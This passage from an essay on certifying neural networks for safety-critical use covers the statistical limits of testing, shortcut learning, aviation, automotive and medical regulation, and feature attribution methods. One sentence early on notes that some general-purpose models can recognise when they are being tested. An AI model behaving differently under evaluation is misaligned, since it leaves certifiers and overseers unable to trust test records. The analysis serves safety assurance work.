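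By the 3/n rule, A and B each have a failure probability of at most 3 in 10,000 per landing, with 95% confidence. Suppose B fails to see the pad whenever the windsock is missing, which happens on one landing in 100,000, when someone has taken it down for repair. B's true failure probability is then one in 100,000, well inside the limit. There was a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 test landings would include a missing windsock.

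Later, the operator opens pads on rooftops, where the windsock is out of view. A still works, but B misses every rooftop pad and may recommend landing beside a motorway bridge that has a windsock to warn drivers of crosswinds. The limit of 3 in 10,000 was correct for the conditions that the tests sampled, which did not include these.

If two networks have identical test records but one relies on a shortcut, a certifier who judges by the records alone must certify both or neither. Trained networks do take such shortcuts, and some general-purpose models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes a clean record even weaker evidence of safety.

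Having several networks vote might not expose the shortcut either, because three networks trained on the same pictures could all learn to look for the windsock. Engineers of conventional software ran into this problem when they had separate teams write the same program. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 such programs processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. They also show how testing can miss the problem. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their errors were independent, two would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably still not reveal a joint failure.

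The thought experiment has a limit, because an engineer who suspects the windsock can take it down and run another test, which B will fail without anyone having to explain its decisions. But the engineer needs a reason to suspect the windsock rather than the fence, the shadows or the colour of the concrete, and the possible shortcuts are endless. An explanation could supply that reason without being reliable, because the test would show whether the suspicion was right. The thought experiment therefore supports using explanations to decide what to test, which is less than premise 3 claims.

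### What an explanation would add

Suppose engineers pick 300 landings at random, obtain a faithful explanation of each, and find that the network used the painted circle in all 300. The 3/n rule applies to these explanations as it does to any random sample, so the network could still be using something else on as many as 1% of landings. To bring that limit down to one in a billion, the engineers would have to explain 3 billion landings.

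Explanations can be much better than tests at finding faults. Network B relies on the windsock in every landing, including those it gets right, so one faithful explanation would expose the fault. An ordinary test would reveal it only on the rare landing without a windsock. Explanations of individual decisions are therefore useful for finding faults that are present in every decision but seldom cause harm.

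Explanations of individual decisions are much less useful against a fault that lies dormant, like the maintenance-code branch in the horn program. An account of a thousand ordinary warnings would not reveal it. Such faults are common in conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A network might likewise respond to a rare pattern that appears in none of the decisions its engineers chose to explain.

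Ruling out a dormant fault requires a global explanation, which must show both what the network responds to and that nothing else affects its output. The second is much harder to show. An engineer can show that the painted circle matters by covering it up, but no comparable experiment shows that nothing else matters. Engineers also cannot use the uniformity hypothesis to infer how a network behaves between tested cases, because the hypothesis fails for networks.

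Even a complete global explanation doesn't include a failure rate, but engineers can use it to decide which rates to measure. If they know that A depends on the circle, they can find out how often snow or wear hides the circle and multiply that by the probability that A then gives a wrong answer. This replaces a rate too small to observe with rates they can measure. Engineers already calculate the reliability of machines from the reliability of their parts. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about that method also applies here. The result is only as good as the model behind it, and a model based on the design can leave out whatever the designers overlooked.

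The certifier also has to allow for the possibility that the explanation is wrong. Suppose the network fails at 10⁻⁹ per hour if the explanation is right and at 10⁻⁵ if it is wrong, and the certifier sees a 1% chance that it is wrong. The expected rate is then:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is 100 times the level A figure, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the explanation. For that doubt to contribute no more than 10⁻⁹, the certifier would have to put the chance that the explanation is wrong at one in 10,000 or less. Tests can help by limiting how high the failure rate could be if the explanation were wrong. The 10⁻⁵ in this example is roughly what 300,000 hours of operation without a failure would support.

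So premise 3 is too strong if it means that an explanation alone would be enough at the highest level. It is plausible if it means that a faithful global explanation, together with tests, would give a certifier much better grounds than tests alone. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, defend a position close to the second reading. They compare explaining a model to inspecting a structure, and want certifiers to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", by which they mean keeping the performance tests and adding explanations. They would check the explanations against known physics and see how they change when conditions change. They don't test this programme experimentally, and they acknowledge that explanations can be illusory, which is the doubt that most affects the calculation above.

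### Perfect models and unexplained drugs

Vinuesa and colleagues consider an objection to their own view: a perfect model would never fail, so nobody would need to understand how it works. They call this rather utopian, given the current state of machine learning and of engineering generally. A better reply is that a certifier could not recognise a perfect model from its test record, since B's record was also perfect before the rooftop pads opened.

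Perfection is sometimes a realistic goal for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini describe efforts to avoid and remove faults as evidence that a program may have none left, and say that some nuclear protection systems could in principle consist of a few lines of code. But a program can only be perfect relative to its specification, and a network that reads runway signs has no complete specification.

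The comparison with medicine is harder to answer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown, and that checking whether something works can matter more than explaining how. He was responding to people who want each medical recommendation justified by the principles of the field, whereas the argument for certification concerns mechanism. His point still applies, and a well-designed trial might be enough to certify a network if a clinical trial is enough to approve a drug.

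Trial evidence might be enough when the trial can reach the required level. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect, the upper limit on its frequency is one in 1,000. That can be acceptable for a drug, since the patients are already ill, the doctor can stop the treatment, and the alternative may be worse. Nobody would accept a landing system on the same evidence. Later patients will also have much the same bodies as those in the trial, whereas a network's surroundings can change as abruptly as they did for B. London's argument is therefore strong against a general rule requiring explanations for every medical network, but it barely weakens the argument for requiring them at level A.

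### Trusting what is reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people can be justified in trusting a medical system without transparency if it is reliable. The evidence of reliability they accept includes software checks, robustness tests, a history of successful use and expert judgement. They add that trustworthy results do not by themselves settle whether a doctor ought to act on them.

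Most supporters of the certification argument could agree that reliability justifies trust. What they doubt is whether anyone can know that a network is reliable enough when it may fail only once in a billion hours. A history of success is weak evidence at that level. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and an observer with no other reason to trust it. The probability that its next system will also succeed is:

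(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 successes, the formula gives the next system a 21/22 chance of success, or about 95%. That leaves nearly a 5% chance that it falls short, and the formula assumes that it resembles the earlier systems.

But Durán and Jongsma don't rely on test results alone. Other evidence of reliability could close the gap that testing leaves, and a certifier could then do without the explanation. That would make premise 4 false but would not affect premise 2. Whether mathematical proof or a runtime monitor can close the gap depends on those methods, not on the arithmetic of testing.

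### Licensing people

Examiners and medical boards license pilots and doctors without asking for an account of how their brains work. The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues have argued that demanding more transparency from machines than from people is a double standard. Asking people for their reasons doesn't clearly remove this difference in standards, since those reasons may also be after-the-fact justifications.

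Examiners of human pilots already know a great deal about people in general. A pilot who can recognise a landing pad with a windsock can also recognise one without it, so an examiner needn't test for this. A short flying test is informative only because examiners have this background knowledge. They would learn much less from giving the same test to a neural network, whose mistakes may not resemble human ones. An explanation of how the network reaches its decisions could supply some of the missing knowledge, and so could long experience with similar networks.

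A network also differs from a pilot in that it can be copied. One pilot's bad habit affects only that pilot's flights, and the other pilot in the cockpit may notice it. If 1,000 aircraft carry the same frozen network, they all share its faults and may all fail together when conditions change.

Another difference Vinuesa and colleagues mention is that doctors go through extensive specialised training before they practise, and there are established ways to audit their wrong decisions, so it is relatively clear who is liable. This is a good reason to keep detailed records of what a network did, but a weaker reason to require an explanation before the network is allowed to operate, because doctors' mistakes are audited only after they happen.

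The charge of a double standard is most convincing for cars, which are usually judged against human drivers. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the US death rate is nearly three per 10 million hours of driving, and a large fleet can drive enough within years to demonstrate that it meets that rate. If a car's record over hundreds of millions of miles shows that it kills fewer people than human drivers do, banning it because nobody can explain its networks would lead to more deaths. But that record comes from cars already in service, so whoever grants the first permit has to rely on other evidence.

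## What regulators and safety standards require

None of the main regimes for aircraft, cars or medical devices requires the certifier to refuse every applicant who lacks a faithful account of the network's computation. EASA comes closest. It expects explanations of almost every network in a safety-related aviation system, but has a procedure for applicants who cannot fully provide them.

Rules that mention explanation differ on who should receive it and what happens if it is missing. A message on a pilot's display and a technical report to a certifier can both count as explanations, but only the report is likely to reveal that a landing aid relies on the windsock.

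### The standing of EASA's objectives

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, centers on a list of numbered objectives for applicants. For many of them, the agency adds an anticipated means of compliance, which is a way of meeting the objective that it expects to accept. EASA describes these as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, so the paper is not binding by itself.

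EASA can make its objectives, including those on explainability, more than advice in a particular project. It did so with *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition, which is a rule the agency adds when a design has novel features that the ordinary rules do not cover. Applicants had proposed building neural networks into systems awaiting certification, and the agency found that its rules for small aeroplanes had no adequate provisions on explainability. The special condition therefore calls on applicants to show compliance with "each applicable objective" in the first issue of the concept paper.

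How much explanation EASA wants also depends on who makes the decisions. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or takes no part. The second issue covers Levels 1 and 2. These levels are separate from the assurance levels, so a system that only points out nearby aircraft to the pilot belongs to Level 1 but could still be safety-critical.

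### Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

EASA describes explainability as "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". It defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how the system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The definition therefore covers process-level explanation. The word "reliable" is the closest it comes to requiring faithfulness.

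The agency divides explainability into two kinds, by audience. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who want to anticipate and understand what the system does. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers and safety investigators, who want to determine how inputs cause outputs, find the model's limits and detect bias. Nine objectives cover this second kind, and only EXP-03 clearly calls for an account of the network's computation.

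| Objective | What the applicant should do | Does it need an account of the computation? |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone except end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise | No |
| EXP-02 | Work out what each of them needs to have explained | No, but it sets the goals |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs | Yes |
| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in each output | No |
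| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay inside the operational design domain | No |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay inside the stated performance limits | No |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the stated level | No |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring | No |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | No |

Under EXP-02, explanations should support at least these goals, which are easiest to see in the landing aid that recognises pads by their windsocks:

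- **A stronger input-output link.** Engineers should be able to see that the windsock, rather than the painted circle, leads the network to answer "landing pad".
- **Detection of residual bias.** If the checks on the data missed that every training picture included a windsock, an explanation might still reveal the skew in the trained network.
- **Absence of unintended behaviours.** Engineers should have grounds to believe that nothing else in the picture, such as a rare pattern on the ground, can trigger a wrong answer.

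The goal concerning unintended behaviours is by far the hardest to meet. It requires a global explanation, because explanations of individual landings cannot rule out a dormant fault. Yet EXP-03 allows methods "at AI/ML item and/or output level", where the item is the whole model and the output is a single result. An applicant could therefore propose only local methods, though the agency could reply that these do not meet the needs identified under EXP-02.

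The concept paper refers readers to an earlier project by the agency and Daedalean, a Swiss flight-software company, for examples of suitable methods. To explain an image-reading network as a whole, engineers can visualise its filters (the patterns its layers respond to) or find the inputs that activate parts of it most strongly. To explain one output, they can use a saliency map, which marks the areas of the picture that supposedly mattered most. The project's report, by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, aimed to identify gaps in learning assurance that such techniques could fill, "if any". The agency treats its list of methods as illustrative and expects better ones to emerge.

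EASA sets no minimum score for a saliency map, no number of decisions to explain, and no test of whether the map matches what the network computes. Suppose an applicant submits maps that highlight the painted circle in all 300 sampled landings. The concept paper gives a certifier no way to decide whether those maps are faithful, and a certifier who accepts them on sight is judging only whether they are plausible. This is a serious gap in objectives meant to support a safety argument, although it would be hard to fill while researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness.

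### Confidence first, explanation second

EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for confidence in the network's performance and intended behaviour, and says that explainability is "impractical" without this confidence. People who argue for requiring explanations reverse this order, because they expect an explanation to give a certifier the confidence that tests alone do not.

Learning assurance follows what Cima and colleagues call a W-shaped process. Conventional development is V-shaped, with engineers working down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of the code and the system. For a network, the process has an extra rise and fall in the middle. Developers collect and prepare data, train the model and check it on the test set. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and check it again, because the conversion could change its behaviour. The process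 ends with an independent check of the data.

The agency's order makes practical sense, because engineers gain little from a faithful account of a network that has failed its tests and that they are about to retrain. But the two kinds of evidence depend on each other, since the agency expects explanation methods to support the objectives of learning assurance. It also concedes that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of complex models, mainly neural networks, transparent enough. Even so, it does not rely on explanation as its main source of confidence.

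Most of what the agency lists under explainability concerns monitoring and records. Under EXP-05, the landing aid would have to check whether each picture falls within its operational design domain. If the developers had limited that domain to pads on the ground, the system could warn the pilot before the first rooftop landing. If they had specified only "landing pads in daylight", a warning would depend on the system detecting that rooftop pictures differ statistically from those in the original domain. Neither warning requires anyone to know that the network uses the windsock.

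The recording objective, EXP-09, matters most after an accident. The agency's anticipated means of compliance include storing enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and, if the system is on board, using memory that survives a crash. Investigators would then have the data they need to find an explanation, but the objective does not require the applicant to have one beforehand.

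### Explanations for pilots and controllers

Ten further objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, deal with end users. EASA sees no need for special explanations at Level 1A, where the system only presents information and the pilot works much as before. It does see a need from Level 1B, for example when an assistant recommends an airport for a diversion. Level 3B has no end user, but EASA still expects the development objectives to apply.

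An explanation for an end user should be clear, and relevant enough for the user to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. The agency suggests that the explanation might include the goal of the decision, the sources of the data, or the steps and the weight given to each factor. It should be brief when time is short, because a pilot in an emergency cannot absorb a long one. The crew should know before the system lowers the landing gear, since this changes how the aircraft flies. In some urgent situations, the explanation can wait until afterwards. The agency also counts what pilots learn in training as "latent explainability", because it lets them work out the system's reasons.

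The agency wants explanations to help users trust the system, but notes that some should reduce that trust, such as a warning that the system is malfunctioning. It also lists many other influences on trust, including earlier good experiences with the system, so a pilot's trust is poor evidence that the explanations are true.

EXP-17 most directly addresses whether an explanation is true. The applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task. The agency offers no anticipated means of compliance for this one-sentence objective. If the landing aid displayed "painted circle recognised" after finding only a windsock, the message would be clear, brief and on time, but invalid. The applicant would need a separate test to discover the error, such as covering the windsock and checking whether the message and the answer change.

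### When the black box stays closed

The concept paper has a separate block of objectives called AI safety risk mitigation, because EASA expects that applicants will sometimes be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough. Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the objectives for explainability and learning assurance are sufficiently covered or whether the remaining risk needs another layer of protection. If it does, the applicant provides that layer under SRM-02. EASA suggests monitoring the network's output and handing over to a conventional backup system, or letting the user switch the function off.

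These objectives are the main reason not to read the agency's demand for explanation as a strict condition. An applicant with a partial explanation can still seek approval by limiting the harm the network could do. The agency does not fully accept premise 4 of the certification argument, that no other evidence would do as well as an explanation. It accepts that protection against a failure can sometimes take the place of knowing why the failure would occur.

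Mitigation can make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but it cannot replace the safety assessment, the information security work or the ethics assessment. It should be proportionate to the remaining risk. The agency thinks mitigation is more likely to be necessary when the system has more authority or the function is more critical. It also wants applicants to include the mitigation in the safety assessment.

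Citing limited experience in service, the agency does not yet accept machine learning at levels A and B, regardless of any mitigation or explanation. It limits unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels, to level D, and notes in particular that it is difficult to establish how well such a model will perform on new data.

The agency also does not let applicants avoid such limits by dividing a critical function between independent items inside the machine learning component and developing each to a lower assurance level, as engineers sometimes can in conventional systems. An applicant could not, for example, split a level B function between two level C networks that check each other. This rule is sensible if both networks might have learned to rely on the same misleading cue, such as a windsock, because they could then fail together.

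For now, EASA excludes neural networks from the levels where the case for requiring an explanation is strongest. Even a developer who could fully explain a network would not be able to certify it at those levels. EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience grows, but it does not name a faithful explanation as the condition for lifting it.

### From concept paper to regulation

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) lists its contents as detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the NPA covers Level 1 and 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, much the same scope as in the concept paper.

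The main change is legal. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and intends it as a framework that can eventually cover all of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA's account of the framework. It keeps explainability, risk mitigation, human oversight and an initial limit on how critical an AI system may be, and EASA will not allow systems to keep learning in service. According to that account, explainability in operation helps people understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. This helps operators, but it does not by itself give a certifier evidence about unintended behaviour.

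The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system. Taken literally, these demands conflict. Dmitriev and colleagues found that an unexplained network can meet every level D objective under the existing standards. A ban on black boxes would therefore hold networks to a higher standard than other software at that level.

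The proposal has not yet become law. EASA (2026) still listed NPA 2025-07 as a proposal when it described its work to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal was planned for 2026 to connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the agency's programme running until 2027.

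The conference paper describes explanation more loosely than the concept paper did, as information for understanding a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs", at a level "fit for the safety and operational context". It omits the 2024 definition's reference to how a system produces its results. The agency's suggested questions for authorities to put to applicants cover data, testing, monitoring and access to evidence, but explanations appear only under the human role, alongside alerts, override and training. These differences may be a matter of emphasis, since this is a short paper for other regulators and not a legal definition. Still, they suggest that the agency is not moving towards a stricter demand for process-level explanation.

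The guidance is expanding to systems with more authority. EASA (2026) opened a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August 2026. The draft adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Explanation for certifiers matters more at Level 3, because there may be nobody present during the operation to notice a mistake.

### The FAA and the industry standard

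The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for the agency's own work and places no duties on applicants. It separates learned AI, which is frozen before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA proposes to proceed step by step, starting where the risk is lower, and to rely on industry standards where it can. It warns against treating AI systems as if they were people, because those who design and operate an aircraft remain responsible for its safety.

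An American applicant therefore still follows the existing safety rules, which concern the effects and probabilities of failures. When a design is new, the FAA can settle the certification terms with the applicant in a document called an issue paper. In principle, an issue paper could call for an explanation of a particular network, but no general rule does.

Both agencies look to a standard that the engineering body SAE (which calls it ARP6983) and its European counterpart EUROCAE (which calls it ED-324) have been drafting together. Its title describes it as a process standard, with "process" used in the same sense as in DO-178C, for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. EASA expects such standards to help complete its means of compliance. They could give certifiers much better records of how a network was specified, trained and checked without explaining how it computes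 its outputs.

### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO 26262, the car standard, mainly covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers danger from a system that works exactly as built but is not good enough for the situation. A network that brakes only when the dashboard light is on fits this description, since nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe, and search for unknown hazardous ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

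ISO 21448 does not require developers to explain how a network computes its outputs. They could still use an explanation to decide which scenarios to test first when looking for hazardous ones.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must later replace, renew or withdraw. It calls for an assurance argument for the AI system, which is a form of safety case. Explainability is one of several properties that can support this argument, and developers can combine it with evidence about data, tests, design and monitoring in service. The specification does not require any particular kind of explanation, but researchers have begun to derive criteria for explanations from its clauses.

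Outside the car industry, the general standard IEC 61508 is older than today's networks and handles AI bluntly. It grades safety functions from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding, and recommends against using AI to correct faults at grades 2 and above. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) offers a finer scheme with three classes of AI technology:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under the existing safety standards.
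- Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but for which engineers can identify other methods that achieve the necessary properties.
- Class III covers technology for which no such set of methods is known.

The report discusses a lack of transparency and explainability as a source of risk, alongside others such as changing surroundings and deliberate attacks. An unexplained network can in principle belong to Class II if other methods make up for the missing explanation. Because the document is a technical report, it contains information but no requirements. ISO and IEC started the 22440 series to turn this material into requirements, guidance and worked examples.

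### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, and it has never generally required an explanation of each output. Most reached the market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology, safety and effectiveness.

The FDA has accepted evidence of clinical performance in place of an explanation of how a program reaches its decisions. In 2018 it allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and can return a result without a specialist interpreting the picture. The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients at 10 clinics, in which the program correctly detected more than mild disease in 87.4% of the patients who had it and gave the right answer for 89.5% of those who did not. The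 rule that the FDA then made for this type of device calls for evidence of clinical performance, tests with users, a training programme and documentation of the algorithm, though describing an algorithm does not explain its decisions.

This approach is close to London's view that a good trial can matter more than a known mechanism. It works here because missing one patient in eight may be acceptable in screening, particularly if the alternative is no examination, and 900 patients are enough to measure a miss rate that high.

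In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of guiding principles. They define transparency as clear communication of information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". The phrase "when available" allows for cases where the logic is unavailable. The principles are recommendations, so a manufacturer can leave a device's logic unexplained and still obtain authorisation.

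An adequate explanation can remove the need for FDA review of some medical software. Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption. Faithful explanations are especially important here, because a convincing but false one could leave both the doctor and the regulator without a real check.

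### The EU Artificial Intelligence Act

The AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of products and listed uses in areas such as employment, credit and policing. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation or person using the system. Their instructions for use must cover the system's ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable".

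Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. The interpretation tools available are one factor in judging whether they can. Both articles are binding, but they concern how people use the output. A radiologist who has read that 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 turned out to have the disease might interpret that score correctly, and find it useful, without any account of how the network arrived at it.

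Annex IV lists what the developer must put in the technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. For a neural network, a developer could describe the layers, the loss and the training method and claim to have given the general logic. An authority could reply that the logic includes what the trained network responds to. The wording allows both readings, but the first is easier to satisfy because it requires only a development record.

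Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to a right to an explanation. People significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This helps someone refused a loan, but does little for safety certification. The right applies after a decision and excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic control and electricity supply. It also covers only the Act's list of sensitive uses, so a pedestrian could not use it to find out why a car's neural network failed to brake.

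Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own approval rules. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI, and EASA cites this article in its proposal. The effect of Articles 13 and 14 in aviation therefore depends on how EASA and the Commission write them into those rules.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission was still inviting comments in June 2026 on how to tell which systems are high-risk.

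### The requirements side by side

The table shows the requirements as of autumn 2026. "Strength" refers only to the demand for an explanation, which can be weak even in an otherwise strict regime.

| Regime | Wording | Strength | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, technical audience | "identify and document the methods" | Expected, and applied through a special condition in some projects; risk mitigation can cover a shortfall | Documented needs and methods, confidence estimates, monitoring and recorded data |
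| EASA concept paper, end users | "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" | Expected from Level 1B, with no stated test of validity | Clear, relevant, timely and valid explanations |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Explainability as one part of a wider framework | Proposed, not yet law | Depends on the final rules |
| FAA roadmap | No wording that binds applicants | Absent | Compliance with existing safety rules and any terms set for the project |
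| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | "Process standard" | Industry standard, not a legal condition | Evidence of how people developed and checked the system |
| ISO 21448 | Absence of unreasonable risk | Absent | Analysis and tests of hazardous scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Assurance argument for the AI system | One kind of evidence among several | A convincing argument, with or without explanations |
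| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Lack of explainability as a source of risk | Information only | No compliance test |
| FDA authorisation | "when available, logic" | Recommended | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, with suitable information for users |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | "sufficiently transparent" | Binding once the high-risk duties apply, but about using the output | Instructions and tools that let people interpret and override the output |
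| AI Act, Article 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations" | A right for affected people, not a condition of approval | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

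## Feature attribution methods and their failures

An applicant who has to explain an image-reading network to EASA will probably submit saliency maps, since the agency lists them among its examples of suitable methods. A saliency map is a form of feature attribution, which gives each feature of one input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for its contribution to the output. The common methods use different definitions of "contribution", so their scores can conflict even when each calculation is correct.

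### How the methods compute their scores

Let S be the network's score for one answer, such as "landing pad". Gradient saliency measures how much S would change if a pixel became slightly brighter:

score of pixel j = ∂S/∂x_j

Training also computes gradients, but with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. One backward pass through the network scores every pixel, so the method takes little compute.

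Gradient attribution fails when the score saturates. Suppose the score S rises with the brightness x of a painted marking until both equal 1, then stays constant. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the marking alone produces the score.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input x̄, often a black picture, and changing it gradually into the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance:

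score of pixel j = (x_j − x̄_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_j (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

As the marking goes from 0 to 2, its gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to the difference between S for the picture and S for the baseline. But they depend on which baseline someone chooses. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the picture scores zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

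Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture. The last layer of detectors produces a set of grids A¹, A², …, each showing where one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each grid to get a weight α_k, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

map = max(0, Σ α_k Aᵏ)

The grids are usually much coarser than the picture, so the map marks the area around a windsock and not its outline.

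*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the network. For a photograph, LIME makes many copies with different patches blanked out and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple formula, output ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if not. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the explanation.

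SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(T) be the output one would expect from knowing only the features in a set T. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φ_i = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The last bracket is the change in the expected output when someone who knows the features in T also learns feature i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in T come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the expected output from revealing feature i, across all possible orders.

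Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but a small image of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶, so software can't evaluate every subset and has to approximate. In the experiments for *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues sampled 500 subsets for tabular data and blanked out groups of pixels for images.

### Shapley values for a landing aid

The formula does not settle what it means to know only some of the features. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a picture contains a windsock, and x₂ is 1 if it contains a painted circle. The network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, half the pictures contain both and half contain neither. With two features, the formula becomes:

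φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

For a picture that contains both, v(∅) is 0.5, and v({1}) and v({1,2}) are 1. The scores then depend on v({2}), the expected output given only that the circle is there.

An interventional value function keeps the circle and draws the windsock at random from all the pictures, so v({2}) = 0.5. The windsock correctly scores 0.5 and the circle 0. A conditional value function draws the windsock only from pictures that contain a circle, all of which have a windsock, so v({2}) = 1 and each feature scores 0.25. The conditional version gives half the credit to an input that the network never uses, and a certifier would wrongly conclude that the circle matters as much as the windsock. The conditional and interventional versions correspond to what Pearl calls seeing and doing, respectively.

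The interventional version has a drawback too. It runs the network on pictures that contain a circle but no windsock. The data contain no such pictures, so nothing in training determined how the network should respond to them.

The next two rows of the table show a different problem. Here the windsock and the circle occur independently, each in half the pictures, so the two value functions agree. One network outputs "pad" if either feature is present, and the other only if both are.

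| Network | Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs x₁; x₂ is a copy | Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outputs x₁; x₂ is a copy | Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ or x₂ | Either | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| x₁ and x₂ | Either | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

In the "or" network, both features have positive scores, but removing either one alone doesn't change the answer. In the "and" network, removing either one changes the answer to "no pad". The features tie in rank in both networks, so an engineer can't tell from the ranking whether the network would still detect the pad without the windsock.

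### Finding shortcuts

Attribution methods have helped people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

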